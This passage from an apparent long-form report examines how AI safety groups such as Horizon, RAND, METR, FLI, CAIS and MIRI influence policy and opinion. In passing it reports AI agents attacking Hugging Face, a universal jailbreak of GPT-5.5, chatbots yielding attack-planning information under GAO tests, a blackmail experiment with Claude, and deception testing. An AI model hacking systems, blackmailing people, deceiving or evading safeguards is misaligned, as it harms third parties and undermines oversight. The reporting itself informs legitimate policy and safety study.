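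Fellows then work full-time for one or two years. Horizon funds their salaries, which range from $78,000 to more than $190,000 depending on experience, according to a job notice at Rutgers University. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce and Senate committees.

A congressional office's small staff has to cover every subject Congress deals with, so a free specialist is very attractive. The fellow answers to the office, which can ignore any advice. But the fellow may also suggest which experts the senator should meet and which papers to read, and a senator who knows little about AI can't easily tell what the fellow left out.

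### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

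The fellows were part of a wider effort to influence AI policy. The same month, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

The critics in Politico's reporting feared that this network would draw Congress towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules on harms that were already happening. Their fear is hard to test, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the fellows, but later events don't support the strongest version of it. In 2025 Congress passed a law on a present harm, the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. In September 2026 senators were still writing a bill on catastrophic risks. The fellows could still have taken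 attention from other present harms, such as biased hiring software.

The other charge was that the policies favoured large companies. The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to the funder, relays AI researcher Deborah Raji's argument that licensing would entrench a few rich firms, including those in Open Philanthropy's network. If a licence costs $5 million a year in staff and paperwork, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Exempting smaller models would remove much of this problem, but companies already above the threshold would still have an advantage over those trying to cross it.

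Blumenthal could have gotten the idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. That makes the fellow's influence less certain, but it supports Raji's point that licensing suited at least one large company.

Horizon replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that Horizon was separate from the foundation, and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own legal entity.

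Levine's history of the programme weakens his defence a little. Horizon may well make its own decisions now, but it began as a project for the main target of its main critics. A programme can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening for ideology. If most applicants hear about it through the forums and campus groups that Ahmed and colleagues studied, many will arrive already worried about catastrophic risk. Horizon could answer this concern much better by publishing where its applicants and fellows come from.

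Horizon lists its fellows on a public page, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. The programme is also small compared with corporate lobbying. Fifteen fellows on $190,000 each would cost less than $3 million a year, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's count. But lobbyists spend much of their money trying to get meetings with people a fellow sees every day, so the smaller sum could buy a lot of influence.

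### Staff on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow experts who stay on the payroll of a university or nonprofit. In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies to name anyone they had brought in this way to carry out Biden's AI order. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Cruz thought the agencies must have used outside staff to complete the more than 100 actions the White House had boasted of under the order.

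That was a guess, but his complaint about secrecy was sound. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's personnel office, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) points out. A citizen may therefore have to file a records request to learn which officials have an outside employer.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on such a request. It describes how Jason Matheny, then a White House official, borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to work on AI policy. Matheny had founded CSET, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China.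 Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic.

The records don't show that a donor bought a policy. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic's letter came in 2025, after Buchanan had done his work. People can also support chip controls because they fear China's military. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Even so, one foundation had paid for most of the centre that supplied both men, and that gave the foundation's preferred experts a better chance of helping to shape policy.

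### RAND and the executive order

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became head of RAND. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests.

That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended this as ordinary work for a research organisation, which studies important topics and shares its findings. RAND also described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ mainly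 over how much RAND wrote, which could be settled by publishing the drafts.

RAND had also argued for its ideas in public. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's technology and security policy centre, appeared before a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz later wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Other experts may have recommended some of the same things. RAND's drafting didn't count as lobbying because an executive order isn't legislation.

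Open Philanthropy, which funded Horizon and CSET, also funded RAND's AI work. It gave RAND $16 million in 2023. According to Open Philanthropy, the first $5.5 million was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and he put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2024) gave $2.5 million to support the same two projects. It later gave another $6 million, which Matheny allocated to Alstott's centre.

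RAND receives several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so it could easily survive without these gifts, but its AI policy programme probably couldn't. Matheny decided how to spend the gifts, so his own ties matter too. He sat on Horizon's board, and until December 2023 he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee Anthropic. He was therefore helping to oversee an AI company while his staff were helping to write rules for AI companies.

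### Questions from Congress

On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. They wanted NIST to take care over the safety research it funded, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND. The letter can't have been a reaction to Politico's article about the order, which came out a day later, so members of both parties had their own doubts about the field's research before RAND's drafting became a scandal.

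Cruz's letter to Matheny in September 2024, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), was much more hostile. He asked RAND to explain in detail its part in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and identify staff whose pay came from another organisation. These were reasonable questions, but he also claimed that the order was a plan to control what Americans could see and say, and that RAND had already helped the administration to censor social media.

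He also got some facts wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He wrote that Matheny was still an Anthropic trustee, although Matheny had stepped down nine months earlier. But the conflict of interest was real in October 2023, and RAND would have been in a stronger position if it had published its funding, its drafts and its chief executive's role at Anthropic together, before reporters did.

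President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than 15 months. A paper RAND published in April 2024 had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. NIST's institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the new administration set its priorities.

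### What METR asked the Senate for

Congress took up the problem again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 9 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and complained that it had "redacted many important details", as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports. METR's investigators had worked under OpenAI's redaction terms and could do little about them, whereas Congress can subpoena documents.

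His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents could now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work so fast that companies depend on other AI systems to watch them. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter wanted the government and the companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

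The claim about days of work goes only a little beyond METR's published measurements, since the longest time horizon METR thought it could measure reliably that spring was sixteen hours, or two working days. His requests were also modest and close to METR's earlier ones. He left the senators to decide what should follow from the facts, which helps METR keep the trust of people who disagree.

Hawley wanted much more, arguing that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Several senators supported Painter's call for public reporting. Andy Kim said voluntary measures weren't enough. Blumenthal, who had worked with a fellow from OpenAI, still dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord with the companies, since a company could simply stop being morally bound.

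Painter's and Hawley's proposals may conflict. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a company was careless, but still has to show that its product caused the harm. A public incident report would help show this, so a company facing such lawsuits has reason to publish as little as it can. Congress would probably have to make reporting compulsory for the two policies to work together.

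The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Six House members from both parties had already proposed the most relevant bill in July, so Painter's testimony did not prompt it. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

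Apollo Research has taken a quieter approach, addressing the people who buy and test AI for national security. In 2025 it published a memorandum on how they should evaluate frontier systems, drawing on its own tests of models for deceptive behaviour. That December, Apollo Research (2025) pointed out that Section 1533, a defence provision, closely matched both the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and Apollo's own research priorities. Presenting the research in terms of national security is sensible, because a defence official who doubts that AI could end humanity may still want to know whether a military system will follow orders. However, the match doesn't show that Apollo caused the provision, and Apollo sells evaluations, so it stands to gain when government demands more of them.

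### Working for regulators

The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, also pays METR for technical advice. A regulator has less reason than an AI company to want a flattering answer, so this money threatens METR's independence less than company fees would. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the companies that let METR see unreleased models are the ones the AI Office regulates. They may worry that something METR learned in confidence will influence its advice. METR's internal barriers between projects should help, but outsiders can't check how well they work.

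The UK's AI Security Institute is much closer to being an evaluator itself, since it employs its own researchers and tests models before release. It also supports METR. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now runs Resolution, a research group funded by Coefficient. Such links give the institute expertise, but they also mean that ministers aren't getting two fully independent opinions when it and METR agree about a model.

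The institute's government status hasn't given it final authority over companies. When it tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR had the same difficulty with GPT-4 three years earlier.

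Congress can get some evidence about AI models without the companies' permission or the nonprofits' help. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four eventually produced information that could help someone plan an attack, and that Hassan began planning hearings for the new Congress. OpenAI objected that the GAO had used an old version of ChatGPT. Covert tests of public products also can't assess models that a company still uses only internally. For evidence about those models, Congress depends on the companies or on evaluators they have given access.

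### Influence and trust

Cross's conditions for expert influence fit RAND's work on the order very well. The subject was new and urgent, RAND's chief executive had recently worked in the White House, and officials were still drafting. But the order also shows that these conditions have little to do with whether a policy lasts. RAND needed to persuade only one administration, and the next could revoke the order by signing another.

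Horizon's fellows had excellent access to Congress, but three years after Politico's report, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still writing the Senate's main bill on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers can also know the research well and still vote against what advisers recommend. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, members asked about automated AI research, outside verification of safety standards and an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* welcomed their questions but said Congress seemed ready to block state AI regulation for a decade.

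Politicians reacted more visibly in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Cruz, who had called Biden's order an attack on innovation, was among the Republicans who now spoke of AI's catastrophic risks. Coxon had no institute behind him, but he had worked at the company and was giving up a career in the industry. A warning is easier to believe from someone who gives something up to make it than from a group whose funding depends on the danger. But Coxon spoke after a summer of well-publicised hacks, and may have got a hearing he wouldn't have had a year earlier.

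No published survey or interview study seems to ask policymakers which sources they trust on AI safety. Without one, it is easy to mistake access for trust. A senator may accept a fellow because the fellow is free, or invite a witness who will support a bill the senator has already written. Researchers could ask congressional staff which groups they consulted before a particular vote, whether they knew who funded those groups, and whether any of the advice changed their minds.

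## Open letters and company report cards: the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety

METR and RAND persuade mainly through reports, meetings and testimony. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also address the public directly, and both became widely known in 2023 by getting famous people to sign warnings about AI. Jaan Tallinn co-founded FLI with the physicist Max Tegmark, and Fortune (2023) described it as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. FLI now also grades AI companies on safety. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and helps people enter the field. Since its 2023 warning, it has also worked on legislation.

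Between them they organised three of these four statements. Employees of AI companies signed the fourth.

| Statement | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (FLI, March 2023) | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement (CAIS, May 2023) | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds at launch |
| Superintelligence statement (FLI, October 2025) | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it's safe and the public wants it | 134,015 |
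| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | Develop the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary | More than 1,200 |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for a pause that includes every key developer and that outsiders can verify. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also calls on governments to impose the pause if companies don't stop quickly. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits.

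The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people maliciously added others' names before FLI was ready. FLI improved its checks and promised that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but didn't promise this for all 31,810. Some of the real signatories hedged when reporters contacted them. Most had first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it, and FLI accepted that they didn't all agree with every part.

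No leading company paused. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter. Within a year, Google and Anthropic had released models that they said outperformed GPT-4. FLI could point to some influence on governments, since UNESCO used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. FLI believed that the companies themselves would have liked a pause but felt they couldn't stop alone. Three years later, many of the companies' employees said much the same.

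### One sentence on extinction

CAIS asked for much less. The signatories of its statement agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives the aim of its *Statement on AI Risk* as "common knowledge". A researcher who privately worries about extinction from AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Speaking up becomes easier if hundreds of colleagues admit to the same worry and everyone can see that they have. The launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that people could come to discuss extinction without seeming extreme.

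Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the three leading companies in the field, signed the statement. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact and published only the names of people it considered prominent enough, so it avoided FLI's trouble with fake signatures.

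Governments began to discuss catastrophic risk more openly. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI's potential for "catastrophic" harm. It is impossible to say how much of this CAIS caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many officials. The CAIS statement didn't require the chief executives who signed it to change anything.

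### A prohibition on superintelligence

FLI's 2025 statement was about as short as CAIS's but far more demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, FLI accuses technology companies of pursuing superintelligence without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent.

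Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with Prince Harry and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. That breadth makes the demand harder to dismiss as the project of one party or one circle of researchers.

The signatories didn't all describe the demand the same way. Russell, quoted by CBS News, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how. A regulator could apply it as a demanding safety test or as a permanent ban.

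The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total has since passed 134,000. People could sign on FLI's website or through Eko, a campaigning platform. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, plex (2025) guessed that Eko checked signatures less carefully and that FLI included Eko's signatures in its total. If so, the total is closer to that of an ordinary online petition, though the famous names are solid evidence of broad support.

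No prohibition followed within the year. The next major statement came from people who were helping to build such systems.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which the technology could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

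The signatories hoped to solve the problem named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies would each score 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would score 4 and the other 1. Each company gains one point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve this, but only if someone could detect which companies were racing. That's why the signatories asked for technical tools as well as rules.

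Employees circulated the petition inside their companies before it came out, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* names two nonprofits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on launch day. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and outsiders have to trust the organisers that those 267 work where they claim to. The list includes 533 signatories from Anthropic (47%), 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

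Several signatories have since become better known. Jacob Coxon signed while at Anthropic and resigned in protest weeks later. Jasmine Wang is one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser on AI and chips, is listed as a consultant to Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it himself. Their support gave it more weight in Washington but made signing weaker evidence of courage, since most signers were agreeing with their employers. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

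The idea spread quickly. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development. Amodei's essay, which proposed embedded evaluators, came out nine days later. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* was much less hopeful, because the employees were asking for international cooperation from a federal government that Engadget considered hostile to the idea. Four months after the petition, it's too early to judge who was right.

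### What a signature is worth

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them, but not the pause letter, which would have stopped their most important work. The superintelligence statement was also short, but the chief executives of the leading companies didn't sign it, so brevity alone isn't enough to get their support. Their support seems to depend on whether a text would require anything of them. Four statements can't prove this, since they also differ in date and organiser, but *Pacing the Frontier* clearly takes it into account.

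In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised their judgement. He thought the text was about as strong as it could be without losing important names, and that its ambiguity was deliberate and wise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to that ambiguity. He argued that employees who sign a phrase like "emerging risks" may be thinking of AI that wipes out humanity, while the public thinks of models that sometimes hack other companies. He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers gave a 2–20% chance of collapse and others over 90%. The authorities would close such a bridge immediately, he said, and nobody would issue a joint statement about its potential to improve commutes.

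The signatories' own comments show how much the text left open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped that they wouldn't become excessive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.
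- John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government stepped in.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Because Gao and Sawyer disagree, a senator could not accurately cite all of them as supporters or as opponents of a slowdown.

A letter shows that its signatories were willing to endorse a statement publicly. After May 2023 nobody could honestly claim that only cranks worried about extinction. But experts can share a mistake, especially if they read the same papers and work in the same places, so their agreement doesn't establish that AI is likely to kill everyone. Readers have to examine the experts' arguments and evidence to judge that.

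A letter also can't show how common a view is, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared each company's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with its number of employees on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree. Some had probably never seen the petition, and others may have worried about their jobs.

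A survey is a better measure of expert opinion than an open letter because it also records the answers of people who disagree. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance. These results are alarming enough to justify serious attention, but they also show that researchers are much more divided than a list of signatures suggests.

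### What the public thinks

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public shares their concern. CAIS claimed in a press release that 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future", citing a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 US adults from May 2023. CAIS used the wording of Reuters' headline, but according to the article, those people believed that AI *could* threaten civilisation. Someone who thinks there's a 1% chance of disaster could agree with that.

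Days after the extinction statement came out, the research group Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults. About 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The poll is better evidence of support for that sentence, though agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" required as little of respondents as it did of the chief executives who signed.

FLI commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025, shortly before its superintelligence statement. According to its summary, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Campaigners like to cite these two figures together, but the figures leave out nearly a third of respondents. The wording of the second option also made it unattractive, because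 many people who want companies to keep working on advanced AI would hesitate to choose "unregulated".

The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked a more neutral question in June 2025. Half of 5,023 US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The result confirms that many Americans are uneasy about AI, but people who worry about their jobs or fake videos would give the same answer as people who worry about extinction. None of these polls shows whether voters care enough about AI to change their vote.

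### Distraction and marketing

FLI's pause letter drew sharp early criticism from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models was the first reference FLI cited in the letter's support. They replied that FLI was worrying about imaginary "digital minds" when regulators should be dealing with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without permission. Later that year, critics of Horizon's congressional fellows similarly complained that long-term risks were drawing attention away from present harms.

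FLI and CAIS both replied that society must address present and future harms together. FLI's record supports this fairly well. It backed the EU's AI Act and a US government framework for managing AI risks, and in its pause letter it also called for watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm caused by AI. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on crisis counselling and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks when he announced the extinction statement.

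The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in three online experiments published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the US and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

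This is strong evidence that extinction warnings don't push other worries out of people's minds, at least in the short run. But the experiments measured attitudes after people read a few headlines. Committees can hold only so many hearings and foundations have limited budgets, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects on their agendas. To test this, researchers could track hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings and compare them with those in a field that had no such campaign.

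A different suspicion is that extinction warnings are good for business because they make AI sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the CAIS statement was a marketing ploy. That spring, the chief executives endorsed a dramatic warning and ignored a request to stop. Their behaviour fits the marketing theory, but it fits sincere worry equally well, because someone who feared both AI and falling behind would have done the same.

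The theory that these warnings are marketing is more plausible for companies than for the researchers who organised and signed most of the statements. Many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Meta's leaders didn't sign, though they would presumably have benefited from the same publicity. A true warning can also be good publicity, so actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which is hard to explain as advertising, although it doesn't show what he believed in 2023.

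### Grading the companies

FLI has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024. FLI collects evidence about each company from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. Outside experts use this evidence to grade each company in every category, and they give written reasons. FLI averages the grades into an overall grade for each company.

The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. An indicator might be whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release, or whether it has published a policy to protect whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers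 plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The companies have mostly responded with general assurances. After the previous edition, in July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that the index left out some of its safety work. That's a fair objection to any assessment that relies so much on public documents. Such an assessment will underrate a company that does good work in private and overrate one that ignores its own impressive policies.

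In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best overall grades on the index, carried out the year's best-known hacks. This suggests that the index measures openness and planning better than it measures the chance of an accident. The other companies weren't necessarily safer, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had been running demanding tests of hacking ability and disclosed what went wrong, while a less careful company might never have noticed.

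FLI also has an obvious interest in the results, because it wants to prohibit the technology these companies are trying to build and low grades support that campaign. The grades also depend on the categories FLI chose. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see little reason to mark a company down for having no plan to control it.

The published method helps because readers can undo choices they disagree with, and few campaign groups make their judgements so easy to dispute. Suppose a company gets five Bs, worth 3 points each, and a D on existential safety, worth 1. Its average is 2.67, but a reader who thinks existential safety is too speculative to grade can drop that category and get 3. Readers can also check the evidence for each indicator and whether the experts' reasons follow from it.

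Using outside graders is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because FLI chooses them and some are its allies. The 2025 panel included Russell, who advised on the pause letter, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode, published a joint letter with FLI in 2023 and later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. FLI could invite a few experts who oppose its call for a prohibition and publish each grader's marks separately. If the graders ranked the companies similarly, the index would be much more convincing.

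The ranking of companies is easier to trust than their grades. FLI's campaign benefits if every company looks bad, but it doesn't obviously benefit if Anthropic does better than Meta. Tallinn's ties to both FLI and Anthropic complicate this. SaferAI's ratings also usually put Anthropic first, but he funds those too, so the agreement between the two rankings is less reassuring.

### Who pays for FLI

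FLI is unusual in this field because it doesn't need Coefficient Giving's money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it about $665 million on paper in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. That is nearly twice what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. FLI probably got less for the tokens, since selling so many tends to drive down the price.

A gift of that size lets FLI call for a ban that more cautious funders might find embarrassing, and criticise companies in which other donors own shares. But it also means FLI doesn't have to persuade anyone each year that its campaigns are working. When supporters lose faith, most campaign groups lose money, but FLI could carry on for years.

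Musk was an important early donor who gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. His company received a D in the index, which is some evidence that a past donation doesn't secure a good grade.

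## MIRI and the Center for AI Policy: research or advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research for most of its history before it began to campaign. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress from the start and closed in 2025, when its money ran out. Both asked governments for much stricter control of AI than the leading companies wanted. But MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled since CAIP closed, so a simple dislike of advocacy among donors can't explain CAIP's closure.

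### Why MIRI turned away from research

MIRI had changed its mind before. It originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting such an AI to do what its developers intend. It began a new, engineering-heavy line of research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this research had "largely failed".

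MIRI's 2024 strategy update gives two reasons for what MIRI did next. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built an AI that nobody could control, and it had found politicians and the public much more willing to listen than it expected. A Time article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

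MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. Failing that, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. In its update, MIRI admits such efforts are "very unlikely to save us", but says every other plan it knows of looks worse.

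Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that government science advisers and regulators needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation over the following one to three years. She seems to have been right about federal law, since the Senate's bill on catastrophic risks remains unfinished.

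Readers had other objections. One pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another reader worried that if AI companies made progress on alignment, or seemed to, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings because it was known for saying that alignment was too hard. A third accepted that risk, and thought that MIRI should say what it believes and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong.

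### A bestseller and a draft treaty

MIRI's largest piece of advocacy so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Developers train these systems rather than designing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system will end up with. On this argument, a system much more capable than people could wipe them out just by competing with them for the same resources, even if it didn't hate them.

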